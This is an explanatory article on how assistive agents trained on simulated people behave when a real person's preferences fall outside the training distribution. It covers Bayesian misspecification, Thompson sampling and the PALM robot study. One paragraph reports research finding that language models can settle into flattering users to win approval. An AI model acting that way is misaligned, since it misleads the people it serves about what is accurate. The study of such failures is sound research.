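# What agents trained on simulated principals do when a real person falls outside the training distribution

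## What does it mean for a person to fall outside the simulated population?

Engineers can train an AI assistant in simulation before it meets any real people. They write a program that generates artificial people with different preferences, let the assistant practise on one after another, and reward it for how well it serves each one. They hope the assistant learns a general skill of working out what a stranger wants from how the stranger behaves. The person whose preferences the assistant should serve, real or simulated, is called its principal. The difficulty comes when a real principal wants something that none of the simulated principals wanted.

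*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a small version of the problem, in which a simulated robot arm mounted on a wheelchair has to scratch an itch somewhere on the right arm of a patient with limited mobility. The robot senses its own joint angles, the positions of the patient's joints and the forces of contact, but not the itch itself, so it has to infer the location from how the patient moves. The researchers divided the area of the arm into four equal portions, trained the robot on patients with itches in three of them, and tested it on patients with itches in the fourth. A patient with an itch in the fourth portion has the same arm and the same wish for relief as the others, but the robot has never earned a reward for scratching there.

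### The training loop and its notation

Stripped of detail, the procedure runs as follows.

1. A sampler draws a preference setting, written θ. In the scratching task, θ is the place that itches.
2. A human model, meaning a rule that turns a preference into behaviour, acts on θ. The simulated patient moves as someone with an itch in that place would move.
3. The agent acts alongside the patient. It observes the scene and the patient's movements, but not θ.
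4. The simulator, which does have access to θ, computes a reward from it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so as to raise that reward.
5. The loop starts again with a fresh θ, many times over. Then the designers deploy the agent, and the reward signal stops.

During training, the agent's reward depends on how well it does what the principal wants. After deployment, it no longer receives that reward. If a robot scratches the wrong spot on a real patient's arm, no lower score corrects it. It only observes the patient's further movements, which it interprets as it learned to in training.

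Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, a study of an assistant that helps people build houses in the game Minecraft, use a compact notation for all this. Let Θ be the set of possible preference settings and p(θ) the distribution from which the sampler draws. The human policy πᴴ(a | s, θ) gives the probability that a person with preference θ takes action a in state s. The agent's policy πᴿ(a | h) depends instead on the history h, that is, on all the states and actions so far. The symbol θ appears in the first policy and not in the second, and this asymmetry is the whole of the agent's problem. The two parties share an expected return,

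J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The average runs over draws of θ as well as over chance events in the world. An agent policy that maximizes J against a given human policy is a best response to it. Laidlaw and colleagues let the simulated person react only to the current state and to θ. This is a simplification, since real people also remember what the assistant did a minute ago.

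### Support, and why rare differs from impossible

A simulated principal consists of a preference setting and a rule for how someone with that setting behaves. The support of the training distribution is the set of principals it could have produced, and a principal outside this set is off-support. For a continuous quantity, such as a position on the arm, every exact value has probability zero, so a value belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has positive probability.

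Suppose that one simulated patient in a thousand has an itch on the wrist. Over a million training episodes, the robot meets about a thousand such patients, and each failure with them lowers its score. A robot of limited capacity may still serve them badly because they are rare, but they do affect the training objective. If the sampler never produces a wrist itch, they have no effect on it. Two robots that behave identically with every trained patient but differently with wrist patients then have the same training score, and further training on the same population will not favour the better one. The agent's behaviour with a person outside the simulated population therefore depends on how its learned habits happen to generalise.

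In practice the line is less clear, because many experiments train on a fixed list of simulated people drawn once at the start. One of the tasks in He and colleagues' study uses 36. A kind of person who makes up one per cent of the underlying distribution is inside its support, but has about a 70 per cent chance of being absent from a list of 36 independent draws. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction for tasks in general. Learning from samples already creates a problem of generalization, and the problem gets worse when the test distribution does not share support with the training distribution.

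### Four kinds of mismatch

"Outside the simulated population" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The mildest case is a value between those sampled. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assistive robotics, gives its simulated patients preferences about the force of the robot's touch, its speed and the number of separate contacts. The lower end of a patient's preferred speed range is drawn from 0.03 to 0.08 metres per second, and the upper end from there up to 0.20. A person who likes the sponge to move at between 0.05 and 0.11 metres per second falls within those limits, even if none of the 630 sampled combinations matches exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues' test houses are a more complex example. No simulated builder in training had those houses as its goal, but they come from the same collection as the training houses and use the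 same ten types of block.

A person can fall outside the simulated population even if each of their traits is within the sampled range. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a simulator that varies either friction or gravity but never both at once. A test with low friction and low gravity then combines values that the agent has only seen separately, which the survey calls combinatorial interpolation. Similarly, a simulated population could include patients who are particular about force and patients who are particular about speed, but none who are particular about both. A real patient who is particular about both would be new to the robot, even though it had encountered each preference separately.

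A person may also want a value beyond the sampled range. Assistax draws the lower end of the preferred force from 1 to 2 newtons and caps the upper end at 5. Someone with fragile skin who wants less than half a newton has a preference of a perfectly familiar kind, at a strength that no simulated patient had. (In this benchmark the robot receives the preference numbers as part of its input, so that its difficulty would lie in acting on an unfamiliar preference and not in discovering it.)

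Whether a test value lies between the training values or beyond them can depend on how one measures it. In a simpler task from He and colleagues, the robot moves a person towards a hidden target on a circle. The 36 training people have targets at angles from −π to π/2, and the 12 test people have targets from π/2 to π. The test angles lie past the end of the training range on a number line, but π and −π are the same direction on the circle, so the test targets fill a gap between training targets. An agent that has learned the circular structure faces an easier problem than one that has not.

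The problem is more serious when no parameter value can express the person's preference. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that helps a person make office supplies. The person values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives their relative taste for paperclips over staples. If the person regards both as clutter, no value of θ is right, because none makes additional items unwelcome. The most an extreme value can do is make the person indifferent to one of the two kinds. Sampling θ more densely or more evenly therefore does not help. The person also cannot easily show the robot its mistake, because the example offers no option to make nothing, only two paperclips, two staples or one of each.

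Some preferences that the formula cannot represent do less damage. One example is a person who can use paperclips and staples only in equal numbers. The robot can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the even split is also the best choice for anyone with θ between 4/9 and 5/9. A robot that mistook the person for someone in that range would misunderstand the preference but still make the right choice until its options changed.

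Finally, a familiar preference may come with unfamiliar behaviour. In the circle task, the simulated person pushes at a right angle to the direction of the target, and the robot has to learn this rule to find the target. A real person who pushes straight towards a familiar target breaks the rule, and a robot that had learned it perfectly would look a quarter-turn away from where the target is. The scratching task allows a subtler mismatch. He and colleagues vary how much simulated patients move by penalising effort, and patients with a high penalty swing the arm less and tend to expose the itch to the robot instead of trying to scratch it themselves. A real patient might itch in a well-trained spot but hold the arm in a way that no simulated patient did. In that case θ is within the support, but the pair of θ and human policy is not.

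### People and physical situations

These mismatches differ from unfamiliar physical situations, such as a dim room, a slippery sponge or a wheelchair parked at a new angle. The 2021 survey of zero-shot generalisation classifies differences between training and test environments by whether they alter the reward, the dynamics (how the world responds to actions), the observations or the starting state. A new preference alters the reward. The dim room alters the observations, the slippery sponge alters the dynamics, and the wheelchair alters the starting state, but none of them changes what the patient wants. Experiments do not always separate these kinds of change. Of the 55 environments the survey catalogues, 20 vary the reward, but all 20 also vary something else, so a drop in an agent's score may reflect a new goal, a new setting or both.

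Unfamiliar behaviour is hard to place in this scheme. Once a designer fixes the human policy, the simulated person is mathematically part of the agent's environment, so a person who moves differently is a change in the dynamics. There is still good reason to separate unfamiliar behaviour from other changes in the dynamics, because a patient's movements carry information about θ and something like the friction of a sponge does not. An unfamiliar gesture can therefore lead the robot to pursue the wrong goal confidently, whereas a slippery sponge makes it clumsy in pursuing the right one.

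### Five research traditions

Evidence about principals outside the training distribution comes from five lines of research that developed largely independently. They differ in what they vary during training, most importantly in whether they vary the goal.

Domain randomization means training across many randomly varied simulations so that the real world resembles one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table, varying the textures, lights, camera position and stray objects but not the task. In robot control, designers typically train a policy with memory to do well on average across the varied simulators, then run it on the physical robot without further training (*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, 2021).

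Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with partners without any prior agreement. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) treats the team's common objective as fixed, while the teammates, their abilities and their ways of acting vary; teammates may also have private aims if these do not conflict with the common one. Many methods in this field describe teammates by a set of hypothesized types and assume that any newcomer matches one of them, an assumption that an off-support principal violates.

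Zero-shot coordination is the problem of cooperating well with an unknown partner without practicing together first. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem because agents that train only with copies of themselves settle on conventions that strangers do not share. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) follows the current formulation, in which separate parties agree only on a learning algorithm, so the partner's conventions vary but everyone shares one fixed reward function.

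Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one from little experience. According to Beck and colleagues, the tasks usually share states and actions but differ in reward, dynamics or starting state, so the goal can change between tasks. Two standard assumptions limit the comparison with a deployed assistant: the agent normally still observes rewards in the new task, and, as the benchmark paper *Meta-World* (2019) states, the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks.

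An assistance game is a two-player game with a shared reward that the human knows and the assistant must infer. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original version, both players know the form of the reward function, the set Θ, and the prior over it. These are all fixed, and only θ varies from one game to the next. This is the closest of the five to the training loop above, and it assumes by definition that the person's true θ is in Θ.

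## What does exact Bayesian reasoning do with a person it ruled out?

The case where the person's true θ is not in Θ is easiest to analyse for an idealised agent that never miscalculates. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis about the person before it sees any evidence, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the person behave.

This ideal matters for trained agents because training pushes them towards it. An agent that maximized J with the simulated population would act as if its prior were the training distribution p(θ) and it updated correctly on every movement or request.

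### Why a zero stays a zero

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a preference θ after a history h of observations:

P(θ | h) = p(θ) · P(h | θ) / Σ p(θ′) · P(h | θ′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses θ′ that the agent considers. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescales so that the results add up to one. If p(θ) is zero, the product is zero whatever the evidence. The blog post *musicians drunks and oliver cromwell* (2008) gives the example of a drunk who claims to predict coin flips. Someone who starts out believing this completely impossible will still give it probability zero after ten correct calls, or ten thousand. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the advice to avoid such zeros for anything short of a logical impossibility. A designer whose sampler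 never produces a patient with an itchy wrist has broken Cromwell's rule, probably without noticing.

The remaining probabilities must still add up to one, so the agent has to put its belief somewhere among the people it did consider.

### Belief moves to the nearest type

Where the belief goes depends on a measure of mismatch called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution of the person's behaviour and Q is the distribution that some hypothesis predicts, the divergence of Q from P is

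D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

summed over the possible behaviours x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the hypothesis gives zero probability to something the person sometimes does.

This measure determines the outcome because Bayesian updating scores a hypothesis by multiplying together the probabilities it assigned to each observation. The logarithm of that score is a sum, which changes at a steady average rate as observations accumulate. The rates for two hypotheses differ by the difference between their divergences from the truth. Even a small difference makes the odds in favor of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence grow exponentially with the number of observations.

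Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior, meaning the agent's probabilities after the evidence, ends up confined to a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it may contain several hypotheses if the model is wrong, and the posterior may then keep shifting among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the analysis to very flexible models and showed that the posterior concentrates around the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Their theorem assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution and at least one hypothesis at a finite divergence, so it does not directly cover a person whose habits change.

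"Nearest" here means nearest in predicted behaviour. A robot trained without wrist itches will settle on the trained itch location whose simulated patients move most like the real patient, which may not be the location closest to the wrist.

### A worked example with tea and coffee

Suppose the sampler produced two types of person in equal numbers. The tea type chooses tea over coffee with probability 0.9, and the coffee type does so with probability 0.1. The real principal drinks tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon. The agent watches her at random times, 60 per cent of them in the morning, so it sees her choose tea 60 per cent of the time.

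Each cup of tea multiplies the odds in favour of the tea type by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each cup of coffee divides them by 9. On the logarithmic scale, an observation therefore adds or subtracts ln 9, and the average change is

0.6 · ln 9 − 0.4 · ln 9 = 0.2 · ln 9 ≈ 0.44 nats.

The divergences give the same answer: the tea type is 0.31 nats from the person's observed habits and the coffee type is 0.75. After 20 observations, the expected log odds in favour of the tea type are 8.8, or odds of about 6,600 to 1. (A typical run of 12 teas and 8 coffees gives 9⁴, or 6,561.) The agent is almost certain that the person is the tea type, so it always serves tea and is wrong every afternoon, which is 40 per cent of the time.

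Letting the agent see a clock would change nothing, because neither type's predictions depend on the hour. More observations make the agent more confident but no more useful. After 100 observations, the expected odds between the two types are about 10¹⁹ to 1, and the agent is still wrong every afternoon.

The odds are so extreme because they measure how much better the tea type fits than the coffee type, not how well the tea type fits. If the person were the tea type, the agent should be wrong about one time in ten, but it is wrong four times in ten. That difference is evidence of a misfit, but Bayes' rule doesn't detect it because it only compares hypotheses with each other. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about robots that learn from human corrections, noting that such methods infer which hypothesis is correct without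 checking whether any of them is. A check for misfit therefore has to come from outside the update.

Which type the agent favours also depends more on chance than one would guess from its final confidence. In about 13 per cent of runs of 20 observations, the person happens to choose coffee more often than tea. The agent then favours the coffee type, serves coffee, and is wrong 60 per cent of the time. With 100 observations, this happens in fewer than 2 per cent of runs.

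If a person chooses tea exactly half the time, both types fit equally badly, yet the agent usually becomes confident in one of them. The research note *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) uses the name "Berk's paradox" for this effect, in which the posterior concentrates on one of two equally good models at random, with an equal chance of either. In the tea example, each choice moves the log odds up or down by ln 9, and over many choices they often end up far from zero. After 100 observations, the agent is more than 99.9 per cent sure of one type or the other in about three runs out of four.

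Sampling more finely along the same scale would not help with the afternoon coffee drinker. Suppose the designer adds a type that chooses tea 60 per cent of the time at any hour. This type matches the person's overall frequencies exactly, so the agent's belief moves to it. But tea is the best drink to serve this type at every hour, so the agent keeps serving tea all day. The agent needs a hypothesis in which the person's choice depends on the hour.

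A wrong belief can still lead to the right action, as with the person who needed equal numbers of paperclips and staples. Someone who chooses tea 75 per cent of the time regardless of the hour is also off-support, but the agent can do no better for them than to always serve tea. The same arithmetic applies to someone who has a familiar preference but expresses it in ways the human model does not predict.

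### When the agent's actions shape the evidence

In the tea example, the person chooses her own drinks and the agent watches. But an assistant usually learns from reactions to what it has just done, so its current belief influences what evidence it sees next.

Much of the theory on this point concerns Thompson sampling, a simple method for acting under uncertainty. At each step, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probabilities, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. While the agent is unsure, its draws vary, so it tries different actions. As it becomes more certain, it experiments less.

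*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes how Thompson sampling behaves in the long run with two actions and two hypotheses, both of which may be false. If the hypotheses recommend different actions, the long-run behavior depends on which hypothesis the outcomes of each action support.

Suppose the agent serves a drink and the person rates it out of ten, with some random variation. The agent considers two kinds of person: a tea lover, who would rate tea 6 and coffee 3, and a coffee lover, who would rate tea 3 and coffee 8. The real person rates tea 6 and coffee 8. If the early random draws lead the agent to serve tea, the ratings come in around 6, as the agent would expect from a tea lover. It soon serves nothing but tea and never learns that the person prefers coffee. With different early draws, it would have settled on coffee. Dai and colleagues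 call this the self-confirming case.

In a variant of this example, the tea lover would rate tea 8 and coffee 5, the coffee lover would rate tea 5 and coffee 8, and the real person, who is lukewarm about both, rates tea 6 and coffee 5. When the agent serves tea, the rating of 6 is closer to the coffee lover's 5 than to the tea lover's 8, so its belief shifts towards the coffee lover. When it then serves coffee, the rating of 5 is exactly what the tea lover would give, so its belief shifts back. In this self-defeating case, the agent keeps alternating between the two beliefs however much evidence it collects.

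A third possibility is that one hypothesis fits better whichever drink the agent serves. The agent's belief then converges on that hypothesis, as long as the agent initially gave both hypotheses some probability.

The usual measure of performance here is regret, the reward the agent loses by not always taking the best action. Regret grows in proportion to time if the agent settles on a hypothesis that leads to the wrong action, or if it alternates between hypotheses forever, because its average loss per step doesn't shrink. If it settles on a false hypothesis that still leads to the right action, the loss per step shrinks towards zero. Dai and colleagues also analysed larger sets of hypotheses, and they expect that with many candidates the agent will usually settle on one or a few and will rarely keep moving among all of them forever.

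Economists call the resting points of this process Berk-Nash equilibria. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define one as a way of acting that is optimal given a belief, where that belief is the best fit, in Kullback-Leibler terms, to the evidence the actions produce. They proved that if the behaviour of a learner with a wrong model settles down, it settles into one of these equilibria. In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises students after a first performance. The second performance doesn't depend on the first or on what the instructor said, so poor performances tend to be followed by better ones, and good performances by worse ones, by chance alone. An instructor who criticises poor performances and praises good ones, and whose model doesn't allow for this chance pattern, will conclude that criticism helps and praise harms.

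Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same idea to language models. In their account, a model that cannot distinguish a user's approval from the accuracy of its answer may settle into flattery, because flattering answers keep producing the approval it predicts. They also tested six families of language models and found behaviour that matched their predictions. The theory treats a language model as if it fitted explicit hypotheses and acted optimally on the best one. The experiments give some support to this assumption, but other mechanisms could also produce flattery.

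### What a wrong prior costs on average

These results describe what happens eventually. Many assistants deal with a person for only a short time, and Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give a guarantee for that situation. In their setting, nature draws a person from the true distribution P, while the agent reasons with a different prior P′. The agent uses Thompson sampling and sees a reward after each action. Write R(P, TS(P′)) for the total reward it can expect. Then

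| R(P, TS(P)) − R(P, TS(P′)) | ≤ 2 · H² · TV(P, P′) · B.

The left side compares the agent with an otherwise identical one that has the correct prior. H, on the right side, is the horizon, the number of steps the agent spends with each person. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ assign to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. B is the largest possible gap in average reward between the best and worst actions for a given person. A deployed assistant sees no rewards, but Simchowitz and colleagues extend the result almost unchanged to partially observed decision problems, which include the assistant's.

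The horizon enters the bound twice. If the two agents interact with the same person, their beliefs about that person at any given step differ by at most 2 · TV on average over the histories they might have seen, and their actions differ by no more than that. Over H steps, the probability that the two interactions diverge is therefore at most 2 · H · TV. Once they have diverged, the agent with the wrong prior can lose up to B at every step, or H · B in all. Multiplying this probability by this loss gives the bound. The loss can actually grow with the square of the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed pairs of priors for which it is about a quarter of the bound when the horizon is long, the number of actions is even larger, and the error in the prior is small enough.

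The result applies to a simulated population that leaves some people out. Let a fraction e of real people be off-support, and suppose the simulation represents everyone else in the right proportions. The event "this person is off-support" has probability e under P and zero under P′, and no other event's probability differs more, so TV equals e. With H = 5, B = 1 and e = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 × 25 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.5. An agent could lose up to 5 over five steps, so the guarantee is meaningful, but it weakens quickly as interactions get longer. At 50 steps the bound reaches 50, the most an agent could lose.

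If P contains only one person from the missing one per cent, it has no overlap with P′ and TV is 1. The bound is then 2 × 25 × 1 × 1 = 50, ten times the largest possible loss, so it places no real limit on the loss. An agent could fail this person at every step and still satisfy the average guarantee, because a loss of 5 for one person in a hundred adds only 0.05 to the average.

For an agent that plans perfectly, the average loss from the omission is at most e · H · B, or 0.05. The agent already does as well as possible for the 99 per cent whom the simulation represents, so a correct prior could only improve its treatment of the rest. A Thompson sampler can lose more because it plans imperfectly even with the right prior, and the extra hypotheses in a correct prior may lead it to explore in ways that happen to help everyone. Better planning therefore tightens the bound on the average loss,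 but it does not protect the person whom the simulation left out.

Bayes' rule gives no answer when every hypothesis has been ruled out. Suppose the tea type always chooses tea and the coffee type always chooses coffee. After a person chooses one cup of each, both hypotheses have probability zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. Simchowitz and colleagues mention this in a footnote. When a history is impossible under the prior, they allow the posterior to be any distribution, and suggest going back to the prior as one option. Their bound holds either way, because it already covers the worst case. Esponda and Pouzo avoid the problem by assuming that at least one hypothesis gives positive probability to everything that can happen. Human models with some randomness, like the 0.9 and 0.1 above, meet this requirement. This makes the mathematics easier, but it also means that the agent never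 sees behavior that all its hypotheses rule out.

### A grain of truth

An agent that gives the real person even a tiny positive probability can, in principle, learn to predict that person accurately. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer studied two players in a repeated game who each hold beliefs about the other's strategy. They called it a grain of truth when a player's beliefs assign positive probability to the strategy the opponent actually uses. If both players' beliefs meet this condition, the players eventually predict the course of the game accurately.

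*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates the underlying theorem for agents in general. If the true environment has positive weight in the agent's prior, the agent's predictions converge to the truth with probability one, even if the environment keeps changing. The total prediction error is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the truth. This limit grows slowly as w shrinks, so lowering w from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples it.

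A very small prior probability on the true hypothesis can take many observations to overcome, as the tea example shows. We can add a third hypothesis, that the person drinks tea every morning and coffee every afternoon, and give it a prior probability of one in a million, with the rest divided equally between the tea and coffee types. This third hypothesis is true. After five observations, three in the morning and two in the afternoon, the odds are still about 3,600 to 1 against it compared with the tea type. After ten observations in the same proportion, they are about 27 to 1 against. They turn in its favour before the fifteenth observation, and after twenty they are about 700 to 1 in favour. An agent that spends a month with this person will serve her well, but an agent with a horizon of five observations will treat her as if the true hypothesis had a prior probability of zero.

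Simchowitz and colleagues make the same point about a news website that has only a few chances to recommend articles before a new reader leaves. It is of little use to the site that its recommendations would eventually have become good if the reader has already left.

The delay can be much longer when the agent has to act to learn. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analysed Thompson sampling with two actions and two hypotheses, where the true hypothesis has prior probability p. They found that the worst-case regret over T steps grows in proportion to √(T/p), so dividing p by 100 makes it ten times larger. The regret per step becomes small only when T is much greater than 1/p, which is far more than a million steps if p is one in a million.

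This result arises in a problem with two actions. The safe action gives the same reward under both hypotheses, while the other gives slightly more than the safe one if the true hypothesis holds and slightly less if the false one does. An agent that strongly believes the false hypothesis almost always chooses the safe action, which provides no evidence that the agent is wrong. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) likewise attributes the method's sensitivity to its prior to too little exploration of the best action, and cites earlier work in which the worst-case loss per step never shrinks to zero.

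*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" under which even an agent that plans perfectly may never explore, as long as its current behaviour earns some reward. Such an agent learns to predict only the part of the world it sees. A grain of truth therefore guarantees good predictions about the results of the agent's current behaviour, but not that the agent will try what the person wants.

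It is also hard to include a grain of truth when the person is learning too. Meulemans and colleagues describe this problem for two agents that model each other. If a designer adds the second agent's actual strategy to the first agent's hypotheses, the first agent's best strategy changes. The second agent must then consider that new strategy, which changes its own behaviour, and so on. Theorists have found sets of hypotheses that solve this problem, but only for idealised agents that no real computer could run exactly. A designer who writes the simulated people before training the assistant faces a practical version of the problem, because real users will adjust to the finished assistant's habits and nobody can observe those adjustments until the assistant exists.

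## What do networks trained to adapt do with an unfamiliar person?

In practice, an assistant is likely to be a neural network that contains no explicit version of Bayes' rule. Such a network can come close to the exact Bayesian calculation for people like those it trained on, but it may depart from that calculation for anyone else, which could make its behavior better or worse.

### How practice turns into inference

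In the tea and coffee example, suppose a designer draws a simulated person, lets that person make a series of choices, and has a network predict each choice from the earlier ones. The network needs some form of memory. A recurrent network updates a vector of numbers after every observation, while a transformer takes the whole history as input. Neither receives the person's type. After each choice, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the choice the person actually made. The average loss is

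L = Σ P(h) · Σ P(x | h) · (−ln q(x | h)),

where the outer sum runs over histories h, the inner sum runs over possible next choices x, and P(h) is the probability that the simulated population produces that history. For any given history, the loss is smallest when q(x | h) equals P(x | h), the frequency of that next choice among all simulated people with the same history.

Matching these frequencies gives the same predictions as Bayes' rule. After seeing a person choose tea once, an exact reasoner is 90 per cent sure that the person is the tea type, so it predicts tea again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Among simulated people who start with tea, 82 per cent choose tea next, so a network that learns this frequency makes the same prediction without representing the two types.

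In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) make this argument for both predictors and agents that act. They describe the method as turning a hard inference problem into a regression problem. This is usually called amortised inference, because the calculation is done in advance, during training. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), the match with Bayes' rule is exact if the network is flexible enough and training converges fully. The network then adapts to each new person through its internal activity, without changing its weights. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on prediction problems and on bandits, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and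 their internal computations were similar enough that one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

### Histories that training leaves open

Like a person the sampler never produces, a history h that the simulated population never produces has no effect on training, because P(h) is zero.

Very improbable histories have almost as little effect. Suppose the network also receives the time of day, and it observes 12 mornings and 8 afternoons of the woman who drinks tea every morning and coffee every afternoon. Exact Bayesian reasoning would still favour the tea type by 6,561 to 1. But simulated people observed at those same times would produce her exact choices only about once in 700 million runs. A million training histories would almost certainly not include this one, so the network's answer depends on how it generalises from the others.

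*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same point about networks trained on simulated data to estimate hidden quantities. The exact posterior exists even when the model is wrong, but unusual data have so little influence on training that the network's errors on them can be large. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on software for this kind of estimation, warns that the output may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. In that case, the network's confidence estimates lose their usual meaning.

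A person can also take a network beyond its training data just by using it for longer. Bayes' rule works the same way at any length, but *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that every type of network it tested predicted less well on sequences longer than those in training. The paper treats this decline as a signature of amortised inference.

Many adaptive agents compress the history into a latent code, a short vector that summarises what kind of person they are dealing with. A policy then chooses actions based on this code and the current scene. In the circle task from He and colleagues, an unfamiliar person could be one whose target is in the middle of the quarter of the circle that the training targets leave out.

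- The network may give this person the code of someone at the edge of the gap. The robot then heads 45 degrees off course, much as an exact Bayesian agent would settle on the nearest known type.
- It may produce a code between those for the two edges, which the policy turns into a direction between them. The robot then serves the person well, although exact reasoning from the training population would never have concluded that the target was there.
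- It may produce a code unrelated to the circle. The policy then receives an input unlike any it trained on, and the robot could move in any direction.

### A robot that predicts its patient's movements

He and colleagues built their study around people deliberately left out of training, so it is an early direct test of which outcome occurs. Their method, called PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding), uses three networks. An encoder reads the last four time steps of the interaction and produces a code of four numbers. A decoder predicts the person's next movement from the code, and a policy uses the code and the robot's current observation to choose the robot's action. The encoder and decoder train to reduce

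(predicted movement − actual movement)² + c · D(code ‖ normal),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and a normal distribution, and c sets its weight. The squared error pushes the code to carry information about how this person moves. The divergence keeps the codes together in one smooth cloud, so that people who move alike tend to have similar codes. The policy trains at the same time, partly from rewards and partly by imitating expert robots that know the hidden information.

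When the robot meets a new person, it no longer receives rewards, but it can still compare its predictions with the person's movements, so PALM can keep learning. It records 2,500 time steps with the person, about 150 seconds, and then makes between one and five small adjustments to the encoder and decoder, leaving the policy unchanged.

The researchers compared PALM with several alternatives, including a plain recurrent network that turns the history directly into robot actions, on three increasingly hard versions of the itch-scratching task. In the first, the itches lie along a line. In the second, they can be anywhere on the arm, and in the third, the patients also differ in how much effort they make. The table gives rewards relative to an oracle agent, which has access to the hidden information and scores 1. PALM's scores are from before any adjustment to the new person.

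| Task | PALM, familiar people | PALM, held-out people | Recurrent network, familiar people | Recurrent network, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Itch on a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Itch anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Itch anywhere, varied effort | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

When the itches lay on a circle, both methods lost about half their reward with held-out patients. When the itches lay on a line, the recurrent network did slightly better than PALM with familiar patients, but it kept less than a third of its reward with held-out patients, while PALM kept nearly two thirds. A designer who tested only on familiar patients would have wrongly chosen the recurrent network. In the hardest version, the recurrent network's score barely fell with held-out patients, but only because it also did badly with familiar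 ones.

PALM scored higher than the recurrent network with held-out people in all four tasks, but its lead on the circle is uncertain because scores there varied by about 0.10 between training runs and there were only three runs. Continued learning with the new person helped only a little, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.43 on the circle and by 0.01 to 0.03 in the itch tasks. The gains may have been small because a better code can help only as far as the unchanged policy can use it.

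The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the prediction objective, the score with held-out people fell to 0.30 on the circle but was 0.50 for itches on a line, slightly above the full method's 0.48. Scores fell most, to between 0.11 and 0.24, when the researchers trained the encoder first and then froze it while the policy learned. Training the encoder and the policy together therefore seems to have mattered more than predicting movements.

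### The shape of the learned codes

The researchers also plotted the codes in two dimensions. For people with targets on a circle, the ideal plot is a ring representing the directions, with a small blob in the middle representing the moments before the robot touches the person, when all the people look alike. PALM was the only method that produced the ring, and it did so without ever receiving the angles. The held-out people's codes mostly landed in the missing arc, and they filled more of it after the extra learning with these people. This matches the second outcome above, although the modest reward shows that the robot often failed to turn a sensible code into good help.

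RMA, a method from work on four-legged robots, relies on descriptions written by the designer. In the itch task, the description gives the coordinates of the itch and the part of the arm it is on. RMA first trains a policy that receives an encoded version of this description. It then trains a recurrent network to recover the same code from the interaction history, because the description will not be available for a real patient. In the plots, RMA separated the groups of training patients but did not place the new patients near those with itches on the upper arm, where they belonged.

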